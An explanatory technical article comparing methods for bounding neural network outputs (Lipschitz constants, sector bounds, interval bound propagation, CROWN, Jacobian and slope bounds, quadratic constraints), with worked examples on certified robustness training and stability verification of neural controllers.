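A further experiment shows how much the region matters. In a network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU neurons, the product of spectral norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The gradient at the chosen point had a norm of 0.0015, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any region around that point. As Xu and Sivaranjani reduced the region's radius from 5 to 1/3125, the estimates from their two more accurate variants fell to nearly 0.0015. Random networks may be unusually flat, so the difference may be less extreme in trained ones. For large regions, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method, because the local constant is then close to the global one and takes longer to compute.

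### Training with a Lipschitz limit

Lipschitz constants are also the usual tool for training networks that do not react strongly to small changes in their input. Xu and Sivaranjani compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained with a penalty on its derivatives. Both classified at least 98 percent of the test images correctly. The penalised network had smaller local Lipschitz bounds and resisted deliberate attacks better at every tested attack size, from 1/256 to 1/2.

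A penalty makes small constants likely but does not guarantee a particular limit. Researchers have therefore designed layers that satisfy a limit by construction, often by building the LipSDP conditions into the weights. Kuang and colleagues mention two uses for such limits beyond classification. In learned models of dynamical systems, a constant of at most 1 keeps errors from growing when the model is applied repeatedly. The other use is in the critic of a generative adversarial network, which scores how closely generated data resemble real data. In both cases the limit applies to any pair of inputs, a guarantee that a sector around zero does not provide.

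Kuang and colleagues question whether training needs the more elaborate bounds. They limit the product of spectral norms directly and change the network so that the product is a tighter bound. Each neuron applies both cosine and sine to its pre-activation v. Their slopes are −sin(v) and cos(v), and since sin²(v) + cos²(v) = 1, a small change in v always produces a change of the same length in the pair of outputs. No neuron can become inactive, which removes one reason why the product overestimates the slope. Limiting the product during training then favours weights that remove much of the remaining slack, because when a network has many redundant weights, the optimiser can often reduce the product without changing the network's function much.

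On MNIST, they trained classifiers with ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100. Their method had the lowest training loss for the seven largest limits, and at 100 its loss was about 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, an architecture based on LipSDP. The better fit made little difference to classification, since test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 percent for all methods and limits. The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. With a limit of 1, their networks had training errors 12 to 24 percent below those of principal component analysis, a standard linear method, while the other networks did about as well as the linear method or worse.

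The same design would not work with a sector for each activation function. Cosine equals 1 at zero, so it has no finite sector, although its slope never exceeds 1.

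## How does a sector bound differ from interval bound propagation?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) returns one box that contains every possible output, without tracking which input leads to which output. A sector bound relates each output to its own input, while a Lipschitz constant relates it to another output.

### The algorithm

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a box by its centre μ and its radius r. For each entry, these are half the sum and half the difference of the upper and lower limits. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

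μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|·r.

The centre changes as any single input would. The weights affect the radius only through their absolute values, because each entry of the input can move in whichever direction increases the output most. For an increasing activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, IBP then applies φ to the lower limit μ′ − r′ and the upper limit μ′ + r′. Each layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|, so IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

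Suppose the two-neuron network f(z) = max(0, z1 − z2) − max(0, z1 + z2) has both inputs between 0 and 1, so the input box has centre (0.5, 0.5) and both radii are 0.5. After the first layer, the centres are 0 and 1 and both radii are 1, so the pre-activations lie in [−1, 1] and [0, 2]. ReLU changes these ranges to [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The last layer subtracts the second neuron from the first, which gives a centre of −0.5 and a radius of 1.5. The output box is therefore [−2, 1], but the true range is [−2, 0].

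### Why the box is too wide

The upper limit of 1 combines an output of 1 from the first neuron with an output of 0 from the second. These never occur together, because the first neuron outputs 1 only at the input (1, 0), where the second also outputs 1. IBP still allows for the combination because it keeps a separate range for each neuron.

The possible pairs of neuron outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The smallest box around this triangle has twice the area, and one of its corners outside the triangle produces the false upper limit. This is called the dependency problem, because the neurons depend on the same inputs but the box lets their outputs vary independently.

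Each later layer starts from a box that is already too large and encloses its result in another box. For linear layers, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gives the exact difference in size. The computed radius is |Wₙ|⋯|W₁|·r, while the smallest valid box has radius |Wₙ⋯W₁|·r. Taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling, which is also why Γ is loose.

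IBP's bounds can be much wider than necessary for trained networks. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) tested networks that recognise handwritten digits, with two to six hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. A method that also bounds the derivatives of groups of consecutive layers gave output ranges 10 to 1,000 times narrower than IBP's.

### A large box at the origin and a small box far from it

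The tight sector of the two-neuron network has the upper row [0, −1] and a lower row such as [−1, −1]. We can compare it with IBP by computing the largest and smallest values that these rows allow on a box.

| Both inputs between | True range | IBP | Tight global sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | [−2, 0] | [−2, 1] | [−2, 0] |
| 0.9 and 1 | [−2, −1.8] | [−2, −1.7] | [−2, −0.9] |

The sector is exact on the first box, and it also gives narrower limits for individual inputs. At (0.01, 0.01), it allows outputs from −0.02 to −0.01, while the IBP result for the whole box allows outputs from −2 to 1.

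On the second box, IBP is much tighter. Its range is 0.3 wide, compared with 1.1 for the sector and 0.2 for the true range. With this lower row, the sector's gap at an input z is z1, so it stays close to 1 near (1, 1) no matter how small the box is. The IBP range shrinks with the box and becomes exact when the box is a single point, because IBP then just evaluates the network.

The sector does worse here mostly because it must hold for all nonnegative inputs. A sector for the second box alone can have the lower row [−0.5, −1.5] and the upper row [−0.47, −1.47], which limit the output to between −2 and about −1.75. This is slightly tighter than the IBP bound. But the published recursion for local sectors gives much looser rows on this box, [−2, −2] and [0, 0].

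### Running IBP with a variable box

Montazeri and Siami write that existing bounds, including IBP, generally give enclosures that "do not match the required sector geometry". This is true of a single IBP run on a fixed box, which returns two constants. But one can also run IBP on the box from 0 to z and see how the result depends on z.

For the two-neuron network, the first pre-activation then lies between −z2 and z1, and the second between 0 and z1 + z2. After ReLU the ranges are [0, z1] and [0, z1 + z2], and the output satisfies

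−z1 − z2 ≤ f(z) ≤ z1.

This is a sector bound with rows [−1, −1] and [1, 0]. Its lower row is one of the tightest possible, but its upper row is loose.

The same calculation works for every ReLU network without biases. On a box that starts at zero, each pre-activation has a lower limit of at most zero, which ReLU raises to exactly zero, so the next layer also receives a box that starts at zero. If W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, the result for n hidden layers is

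Wₙ₊₁⁻ · Wₙ⁺ ⋯ W₁⁺ z ≤ f(z) ≤ Wₙ₊₁⁺ · Wₙ⁺ ⋯ W₁⁺ z.

Both matrices lie within ±Γ, because keeping only some entries of a matrix cannot give larger values than taking the absolute values of all of them. For these networks, IBP therefore provides a global sector that is never wider than Montazeri Hedesh and Siami's and is just as easy to compute.

With biases or curved activation functions, the limits are generally not linear in z, so interval bound propagation must be run separately for each box. The output range still narrows as the box shrinks. If no slope of φ exceeds 1 in magnitude, an activation function cannot widen a range, so the output range on the box from 0 to z is at most Γz wide, half the width of the sector bound ±Γz. If f(0) = 0, the range also contains zero, so again |f(z)| ≤ Γz.

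The saturating controller from the section on biases, u = 1 − max(0, 1.5·x + 1) + max(0, 1.5·x − 1), is an example. For states from 0 up to some r ≤ 2/3, IBP puts the first neuron between 1 and 1.5·r + 1 and the second at 0. IBP therefore bounds the output to [−1.5·r, 0], which is its true range.

### Why a fixed interval cannot prove that a loop settles at zero

This controller acts on a system whose state x becomes 1.5·x + u at each step. For states between 0 and 1, the narrowest correct interval for its outputs is −1 to 0. A controller with the constant output −0.25 also satisfies this bound, but it keeps a state of 0.5 at 0.5 forever. The interval alone therefore cannot prove that the state goes to zero.

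The local sector [−1.5, −1] does exclude it. Since u lies between −1.5·x and −x, the next state lies between 0 and 0.5·x, so the state at least halves at every step.

Running IBP again on a smaller box does not solve the problem for this system. If x lies between 0 and r, with r at most 2/3, then 1.5·x lies between 0 and 1.5·r and u lies between −1.5·r and 0. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.5·r and 1.5·r, which is three times as wide as the starting box for every such r. The next state is actually zero, because u always cancels 1.5·x. IBP does not account for this because it treats x and u as independent.

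Running IBP repeatedly can prove that the state goes to zero when the system is stable without control. Suppose x becomes 0.5·x + u and IBP gives |u| ≤ 0.2·r whenever |x| ≤ r. The next state is then at most 0.7·r in magnitude, and repeating the argument shows that the state goes to zero. This proof needs a limit on u that shrinks in proportion to r for every r, however small. A single interval of fixed width would only show that the state ends up in some region around zero.

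The boxes computed by interval bound propagation can grow without limit even for a stable linear system with no network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* describes a system in the plane that rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, shrinks it to 85 percent of its length and adds a disturbance of size at most ε. The state never gets farther than about 4.7·ε from the origin. But interval bound propagation must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright one, so the box grows by 20 percent per step in the long run. After 50 steps its radius is more than 22,000·ε.

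The paper also constructs a small LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The set of states it can reach shrinks in proportion to ε, but for every positive ε the IBP box grows until it is at least 0.94 wide. Systems whose matrices have only nonnegative entries avoid this growth, because computing a box at each step is as tight for them as drawing a single box around the reachable states.

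### Using both bounds together

The method by Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues uses IBP to compute the pre-activation ranges that the local sector bound depends on. Any other method that gives valid ranges could replace IBP. Narrower ranges would give tighter slopes, and fewer neurons would appear to cross zero.

The recursion also discards information that IBP has already computed. When both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, it replaces IBP's limit of 0.1 on the first neuron's output with z1 + z2. We can keep IBP's limit by turning it into a slope, as Montazeri and Siami do with biases. Since z1 + z2 is at least 1.8 on this box, 0.1 is at most 0.056·(z1 + z2). The upper row for the output is then about [−0.94, −0.94], and the upper limit is −1.7, which matches IBP's. Near the origin, this conversion fails for the same reason it does for biases.

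A simpler way to combine the methods is to compute both output ranges and keep only the values that lie in both. The true output lies in both ranges, so their overlap is always a valid bound.

IBP also works where a sector bound does not exist. It allows any biases, any value of f(0), and inputs of either sign. If both inputs to the two-neuron network range from −1 to 1, IBP gives the exact output range, [−2, 2]. The componentwise sector does not cover this box because it requires nonnegative inputs.

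### Quick range checks

IBP is useful when the only question is whether an output can leave a permitted range, such as whether a controller could command more force than a motor can deliver. If the IBP box lies within the permitted range, the check passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the box may be too wide.

The method is also simple enough to check by machine. The researchers behind *TorchLean* proved in Lean that the boxes are correct.

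On the digit networks, Meyer found that IBP took an average of 0.012 to 0.025 seconds. CROWN, which computes linear bounds in terms of the input, took 0.78 to 10 seconds, and Meyer's own method took 15 to 69 seconds. However, VeriNet, another tool based on linear bounds, was as fast as IBP, and its ranges were about as wide as those from the slower methods, so speed alone is a weak reason to prefer IBP for networks of this kind.

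A better reason to use IBP is that it works on a wider range of networks. On a network with six hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, Meyer's versions of CROWN and VeriNet failed on all 250 test images because their intermediate bounds became too large for the computer to handle, while IBP returned a result for every image. IBP also extends easily to activation functions that are not monotone. For example, SiLU falls until its input reaches about −1.28 and then rises, so the algorithm only has to check whether the input interval contains this point.

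### Training networks for narrow boxes

IBP is the most common bound in certified training, which aims to produce a classifier whose predictions provably stay the same when every pixel of an image changes by up to ε. The allowed changes form a small box around the image, usually far from the origin. IBP did better than the sector bound on this kind of box in the example above.

Gowal and colleagues compute a lower limit for the score of the correct class and upper limits for all the other scores. They then train the network to classify correctly even with these worst-case scores. The training loss is a weighted average of the loss on the worst-case scores and the ordinary loss. They start with ε = 0 and only the ordinary loss, then slowly increase the size of the box and the weight of the worst-case loss, because training is otherwise unstable.

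They also avoid some of the dependency problem in the last layer by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the scores are 3·x and 2·x, with x between 1 and 2. Their separate ranges, [3, 6] and [2, 4], overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. The difference is x, which is always positive here, so the first score is always higher.

IBP gives loose bounds for most networks, but a network can be trained so that the bounds are tight. For a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an exact solver verified 32.0 percent of the test images for ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and IBP alone verified 31.6 percent. On MNIST, an epoch of training took 3.5 seconds with IBP, 1.5 seconds without it, and 2 minutes with a competing method based on a tighter relaxation.

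In 2018 these were the best results for most of the tested settings. At ε = 8/255, IBP reduced the share of CIFAR-10 images without a guarantee from 78.2 to 68.0 percent. Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. With images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and ε = 1/255, the network had a verified correct prediction for 6.1 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent correct by guessing.

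The best current methods combine IBP with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which first trains a teacher network on such images. A second network then learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions on altered images while keeping its IBP bounds narrow. The table shows the percentage of test images with a verified correct prediction.

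| Data | ε | IBP in 2018 | Plain IBP, retuned later | AD-CERT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.0 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.0 | 35.3 | 35.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | – | 19.8 | 28.2 |

For small changes to the image, the newer methods are much better than plain IBP, but for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they are barely better. The best result that Melis and colleagues list for this setting, 40.4 percent, comes from SortNet, whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1.

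The IBP term in AD-CERT is essential for the guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255, the teacher classified 72.4 percent of the images correctly under a strong attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student classified 68.4 percent correctly under the attack, and the verifier proved robustness for 65.1 percent. But the student's accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 79.2 percent compared with the teacher's 88.7 percent.

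Training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with IBP. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss function discontinuous and harder to minimise. Another explanation is that IBP training pushes the weights toward values for which little cancellation occurs, an effect Mao and colleagues measured.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, question how much of the reported progress is real. They tuned older and newer methods with the same automated search over training settings, and the older methods improved considerably. At 8/255, plain IBP was among the best choices when accuracy on unaltered images mattered more. On Tiny ImageNet, a tuned method that mixes the IBP loss with the loss on altered images beat earlier results by about 2 percentage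 points, so it probably exceeds the 28.2 percent in the table.

Many published results also use settings that researchers chose using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose the settings for CIFAR-10 using separate images, the results were always worse. The retuned IBP results in the table come from a benchmark with this flaw, so they are probably somewhat too high.

### Is there a limit to what interval analysis can prove?

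Certified accuracy is still far below ordinary accuracy, possibly because networks with tight IBP bounds cannot represent complicated functions. Ordinary accuracy exceeds 99 percent on CIFAR-10.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove results that support this explanation. They consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly, but IBP can't always prove it. If the guarantee has to cover a distance of 0.5 on both sides of each point, no such network has an IBP proof for nine or more points. They also show that with just three points, no network of any depth has a complete proof, meaning one where IBP succeeds on every interval inside each point's region.

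Other researchers have proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some network has IBP ranges arbitrarily close to the function's true ranges. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because a complete proof allows no error. Where two regions with different labels meet, the network's output has to pass through zero. Near that point, the true output is so small that any fixed error can make the IBP range include the wrong sign.

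This limit disappears when networks calculate with the finite set of numbers a computer can store. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any target function rounded to these numbers, there is a network whose IBP range exactly matches the rounded function's range on every box with inputs between −1 and 1. It follows that for every robust classifier on such inputs, there is a network that makes the same predictions and whose robustness IBP can prove. The theorem does not show how to find such a network by training.

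## Which other bounds tie the output to the input?

Linear relaxation bounds, entrywise Jacobian bounds and quadratic constraints on single neurons also set limits that depend on the individual input, as sector bounds do. Researchers applied all three to neural networks years before Montazeri Hedesh and Siami published their sector bound.

### Two lines for each neuron

A linear relaxation bound places the output between two functions of the form a·z + b for every input z in a given box. The best-known method is CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan networks. For each neuron, CROWN picks two straight lines that enclose the activation function over that neuron's input range. A sector also uses two lines, but unlike CROWN's, they must pass through the origin.

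Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the method's current successor, α,β-CROWN. For a ReLU whose pre-activation v ranges from a negative ℓ to a positive u, they use the lines

α·v ≤ max(0, v) ≤ u·(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. If v never changes sign, the ReLU is already linear and both lines coincide with it.

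The calculation starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To get an upper bound, we replace each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. The result is linear in the last hidden layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the neurons one layer earlier. Repeating the step layer by layer leaves a linear function of the inputs. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The ranges ℓ and u can come from interval bound propagation, but running the same backward calculation for every neuron gives tighter ranges.

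Working backward lets terms cancel before the lines come in. For example, let z lie between 0.5 and 2 and take

f(z) = max(0, tanh(z)) − max(0, 0.5·tanh(z)).

Both ReLUs are active, so f(z) = 0.5·tanh(z). The recursion for local sectors works forward and bounds the two terms separately, which gives the slopes [0.02, 0.68]. Backward substitution first combines the terms into 0.5·tanh(z), then bounds tanh with the same two lines, which gives [0.24, 0.46]. This is still a sector because both lines pass through the origin. The published recursion could therefore be improved in this way wherever no neuron crosses zero.

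### The two-neuron network once more

Let both inputs to f(z) = max(0, z1 − z2) − max(0, z1 + z2) range from 0 to 1. The second neuron is always active and needs no approximation. The pre-activation of the first neuron ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is 0.5·v + 0.5. Substituting v = z1 − z2 and subtracting z1 + z2 gives

f(z) ≤ −0.5·z1 − 1.5·z2 + 0.5.

The lower line α·v has no constant term and gives the sector's tight lower rows again, from [−1, −1] for α = 0 to [0, −2] for α = 1. The two methods therefore differ only in the upper bound:

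| Input (z1, z2) | Output | Upper limit, sector row [0, −1] | Upper limit, linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |

The linear relaxation is tighter where z1 + z2 exceeds 1 and looser where the sum is below 1. Both upper limits average −0.5 over the box.

### Why the constant term matters

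If both inputs range from 0 to r instead, the constant term is 0.5·r. This term shrinks as the box shrinks, but on any fixed box the bound still allows a positive output at the origin, where the network's output is zero.

A constant of this kind can invalidate a proof that a feedback loop settles at zero. For the system in which x becomes 0.5·x + u at each step, the bound |u| ≤ 0.2·|x| is enough to prove that x settles at zero. Adding 0.1 to the right side of the bound invalidates the proof, because u could then equal 0.2·x + 0.1, which keeps x at 1/3 forever if it starts there.

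Choosing lines through the origin does not work for a ReLU whose input v can be positive or negative. An upper line p·v would need p ≥ 1 to stay above the graph for positive v and p ≤ 0 to stay above it for negative v. A tanh neuron with v between −r and r has a similar problem, since p would have to be at least 1 for positive v and at most tanh(r)/r for negative v. The sector avoids this by bounding the neuron in terms of the network's inputs instead of v. Because the inputs are nonnegative, max(0, z1 − z2) ≤ z1, which gives the upper row [0, −1]. This removes the constant term but raises the upper bound at (1, 1) from −1.5 to −1.

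When a neuron's input range does not cross zero, lines through the origin can still bound it, but they can be much looser than lines that need not pass through the origin. For example, on the range from 0.5 to 2, tanh lies above the chord between its endpoints and below its tangent at 1.25. At v = 2, the chord and tangent are 0.09 apart, while the sector's lines, with slopes 0.482 and 0.924, are 0.88 apart. At v = 0.5, the chord and tangent are 0.18 apart and the sector's lines are 0.22 apart, so the sector is only slightly looser there.

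### Branch and bound

When a linear relaxation bound is too loose to prove a property, verifiers usually use branch and bound. They divide the box, compute a new bound on each part, and keep dividing the parts where the bound doesn't yet prove the property. α,β-CROWN often splits the input with the largest product of range width and coefficient magnitude in a.

Suppose we want to prove that the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 0.1 on the unit box. The first bound reaches 0.5. The coefficients are −0.5 and −1.5 and both ranges have width 1, so the rule splits z2. The upper bound then peaks at 1/3, in the half next to z2 = 0. Splitting that part three more times lowers the peak to 1/5, 1/9 and then 1/17, so four splits complete the proof.

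The output never exceeds 0, but no number of these splits proves it. If a box runs from 0 to r₁ in one input and from 0 to r₂ in the other, its upper bound has the constant term r₁·r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is always positive. The property therefore remains unproved on the box that touches the origin, however small that box gets. The sector row [0, −1] proves it immediately.

Splitting at the point where a neuron changes sign removes the difficulty, because neither of the network's two linear pieces has a constant term. For a tanh neuron restricted to positive v, the bounding lines tanh(r)/r·v and v both pass through the origin.

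*Clip-and-Verify* reduces the number of parts by reusing bounds that the verifier has already computed. In the example, the first upper bound is at most 0.1 wherever 0.5·z1 + 1.5·z2 ≥ 0.4, so that region needs no further work. The remaining region fits into the box with z1 below 0.8 and z2 below 0.27, where the new upper bound is at most 0.2. Cutting this box in the same way lowers the maximum to 0.05, which completes the proof without any splits. On larger benchmarks, the method reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 percent. It is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers.

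### Limits on every partial derivative

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, bound the network's partial derivatives instead of its output. They compute two matrices with L ≤ J(z) ≤ U, entry by entry, for every z in a region. Averaging the Jacobian along the line between two inputs then gives

f(z) − f(z′) = M·(z − z′), for some matrix M with L ≤ M ≤ U.

This has no constant term, even with biases, and it keeps the sign of each input's influence, which a scalar Lipschitz constant discards.

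With n hidden layers, the Jacobian is Wₙ₊₁DₙWₙ⋯D₁W₁, where the diagonal matrix Dₖ contains the activation slopes in layer k. The weights are known, and the pre-activation ranges limit the slopes. If a ReLU's pre-activation range crosses zero, its slope can be anything from 0 to 1.

RecurJac multiplies the matrices starting from the output and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every entry. These limits often show that a neuron can influence the output in only one direction, which determines the end of the neuron's slope range that makes a given entry of the Jacobian largest. The algorithm fixes the slope at that end and merges the neuron into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a shallower network to bound. This multiplies the running time by at most the number of layers. Fast-Lip, an earlier method without the merging step, gave useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer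 than four layers. RecurJac's local Lipschitz constants were up to about 100 times smaller than those of the best non-recursive method.

The algorithm requires activation functions that never decrease, which rules out SiLU and GELU. α,β-CROWN bounds Jacobians more generally by writing out the gradient calculation as its own function and applying linear relaxation to it.

In the two-neuron network with nonnegative inputs, let s be the slope of the first neuron. The partial derivatives are s − 1 and −s − 1, and s lies between 0 and 1, so

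L = [−1, −2] and U = [0, −1].

Since f(0) = 0, these two rows also form a sector. The upper row is tight, but the lower row is loose because taking the minimum of each entry separately ignores that the same s determines both entries. But the limits also apply to changes of either sign. If z1 rises by 0.1 and z2 falls by 0.1, the output changes by between 0 and 0.2, and this range is exact.

### Slopes from interval analysis

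Interval analysis, the study of calculations with guaranteed ranges, has an older version of these matrices. *Interval Slopes as Numerical Abstract Domain for Floating-Point Variables* (2010) credits Krawczyk and Neumaier with replacing derivatives by slopes from a fixed point c. An interval slope is a matrix S whose entries are intervals, such that every x in the box satisfies

f(x) = f(c) + M·(x − c), for some M in S.

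A slope bound is often narrower than an interval Jacobian because it compares every input with the same point c. For tanh between 0 and 2, with c = 0, the derivative ranges from 0.07 to 1, while the slope from c ranges only from 0.48 to 1.

With c = 0, f(0) = 0 and nonnegative inputs, an interval slope is the same as a local sector. If f(z) = Mz with Σ1 ≤ M ≤ Σ2, the output lies between Σ1 z and Σ2 z. Conversely, if the output lies between these limits, some mixture of the corresponding rows of Σ1 and Σ2 gives an M with f(z) = Mz. Unlike an ordered sector, the slope form also works for nonlinear functions with inputs of either sign, because a negative input swaps the roles of the lower and upper entries in its column.

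Slopes also suit networks with ReLU neurons. *The Effect of Hessian Evaluations in the Global Optimization αBB Method* (2013) notes that slopes can handle some functions with corners, such as the absolute value, and the ReLU function max(0, v) equals (v + |v|)/2. According to Muñoz and Kearfott, in *Slope Intervals, Generalized Gradients, Semigradients, Slant Derivatives, and Csets*, slopes obey a counterpart of the chain rule, so software for automatic differentiation can compute them. For a network, the calculation multiplies the weights by each neuron's slopes, measured from the neuron's value at c. A calculation of this form gave the exact sector of the saturating controller, despite the controller's large biases.

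*A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) uses a refinement called the mixed Jacobian. The path from c to x changes one input at a time instead of following a straight line. While the first input changes, the others stay at their values in c, so fewer neurons can switch. The paper proves that on a box the tightest interval matrix of this kind is never larger than the tightest interval Jacobian.

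The two-neuron network shows how much this can help. Starting from the origin, we first raise z1 while z2 stays at 0. The first neuron stays active, and the slope is exactly 0. When we then raise z2, the slope is −2 until z2 reaches z1 and −1 after that, so the rows are [0, −2] and [0, −1]. If we raise z2 first, its slope is exactly −1, and raising z1 then gives a slope between −1 and 0, so the rows are [−1, −1] and [0, −1]. Each order gives the tight upper row and one of the tight lower rows without a search.

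### One sector for each neuron

The bounds above describe the whole network with a few rows of numbers. Yin and colleagues instead keep a separate sector for every neuron. If a neuron has pre-activation v, output w and the sector [α, β], it satisfies

(w − α·v)·(β·v − w) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint, since multiplying it out gives only terms in v², vw and w². The weights connect the neurons' constraints through linear equations, so the description preserves how the neurons depend on one another.

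In the two-neuron network with nonnegative inputs, only the first neuron needs a constraint, w·(v − w) ≥ 0. Here w = f + z1 + z2 and v = z1 − z2, and substituting both gives

(f + z1 + z2)·(−2·z2 − f) ≥ 0.

The output therefore lies between −z1 − z2 and −2·z2, regardless of which is larger. These expressions are the two tight lower rows, which a single sector cannot use at the same time. At (1, 1) both equal −2, so the constraint determines the output exactly, while the tight sector allows anything from −2 to −1. For every nonnegative input, f equals the larger of the two expressions, so the upper limit is exact.

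Eliminating the neurons by hand is not practical in a larger network. As in LipSDP, Yin and colleagues give each neuron's constraint a nonnegative multiplier and use a semidefinite program to search for multipliers that prove the desired conclusion. The program's main matrix has one row for each state of the controlled system and one for each neuron. For two states and 64 neurons, the matrix is 66 × 66 and there are 64 multipliers. The computation needed to solve the program grows steeply with the number of neurons.

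The semidefinite program also loses some accuracy because it can only use weighted sums of the constraints. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* attributes a similar loss to its convex formulation. It writes each nonlinear function as f(x) = Δ(x)·x and treats Δ as an uncertain matrix in a set defined by quadratic constraints. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) mentions methods that don't use quadratic constraints. They use mixed-integer programs, which combine continuous variables with on/off decisions, and certify stability by comparing the network with an existing robust controller.

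If the resting point gives a neuron a nonzero pre-activation v*, Yin and colleagues use an offset local sector, which limits the slopes measured from the point (v*, φ(v*)). For tanh on a range from ℓ to u, the lower slope is the smaller of

(tanh(u) − tanh(v*))/(u − v*) and (tanh(v*) − tanh(ℓ))/(v* − ℓ).

With v* = 1 and a range from 0 to 2, these are 0.20 and 0.76, so the lower slope is 0.20. The simplest upper slope is 1, but Yin and colleagues note that one can tighten it. Here tanh bends downward over the whole range, so the upper slope can be 0.76. The resulting sector [0.20, 0.76] is 56% as wide as the global sector [0, 1].

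### Fewer constraints for the whole network

Quadratic constraints do not have to refer to single neurons. Yin and colleagues mention earlier work that builds them from limits on a controller's partial derivatives. If an output is zero at zero and its derivative with respect to zⱼ lies between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, we can write the output as a sum of terms qⱼ, one per input, that satisfy

(qⱼ − Lⱼ·zⱼ)·(Uⱼ·zⱼ − qⱼ) ≥ 0.

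The number of constraints then depends on the number of inputs and outputs, not the number of neurons. Inputs can also have either sign, but the constraints treat the terms as independent. In the two-neuron network, the limits [−1, −2] and [0, −1] allow an output as low as −3 at (1, 1), where the neuron's own constraint allows only −2.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) produces verified quadratic constraints for neural networks, and existing stability methods can use these constraints directly. A constraint on the whole network can be much tighter than a sector, as the inequality for f, z1 and z2 above illustrates. The verification does not account for floating-point errors, which the paper leaves to future work.

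### How control engineers use these bounds now

Li and colleagues use linear relaxation to check Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a positive number to every state except the resting point, where it is zero, and proves stability if this number falls along every trajectory. Their verifier combines the controlled system, the network and the Lyapunov function into one function, then bounds this combined function.

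Backward substitution keeps track of how the controller's output depends on the state, whereas interval bound propagation bounds the two separately. For the system in which x becomes 1.5·x + u, with the saturating controller and states between 0 and some r ≤ 2/3, interval bound propagation gave a range for the next state three times as wide as the starting box. Backward substitution gives the exact next state, 1.5·x + 1 − (1.5·x + 1) = 0.

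When a single bound is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the box and can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. The resting point still needs special treatment. In a discrete-time example, Li and colleagues allow the checked expression to reach 10⁻⁶ rather than requiring it to be negative. For continuous time, they leave out a small region around the resting point and prove that every trajectory from the certified region enters it, because it is hard to design a learned, differentiable Lyapunov function that is guaranteed to be positive everywhere except the resting point. Even with such a function, the constant term in the linear bounds could prevent a proof near that point.

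The linear bounds are also differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so they can serve as a training objective. For a model of a drone moving in a vertical plane, a controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Biazetto and colleagues use quadratic constraints, and their certificate covers the resting point itself. Their network controls an unstable diffusion process, which they describe as an infinite series of modes. In the main example, the network receives the two unstable modes as inputs, with magnitudes up to 2 and 30. A separate term in the Lyapunov function accounts for the remaining modes. Both inputs can be negative, so an ordered sector for the whole network would not apply.

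Interval bound propagation supplies the range of every neuron, and each range gives a local sector. Biazetto and colleagues then split each sector into its middle slope and a remainder. For a tanh neuron with a range from −2 to 2, the sector [0.482, 1] becomes

w = 0.741·v + 0.259·x, with |x| ≤ |v|.

The stability test therefore treats the neuron as a known linear gain plus a bounded uncertainty, which shrinks as the sector narrows.

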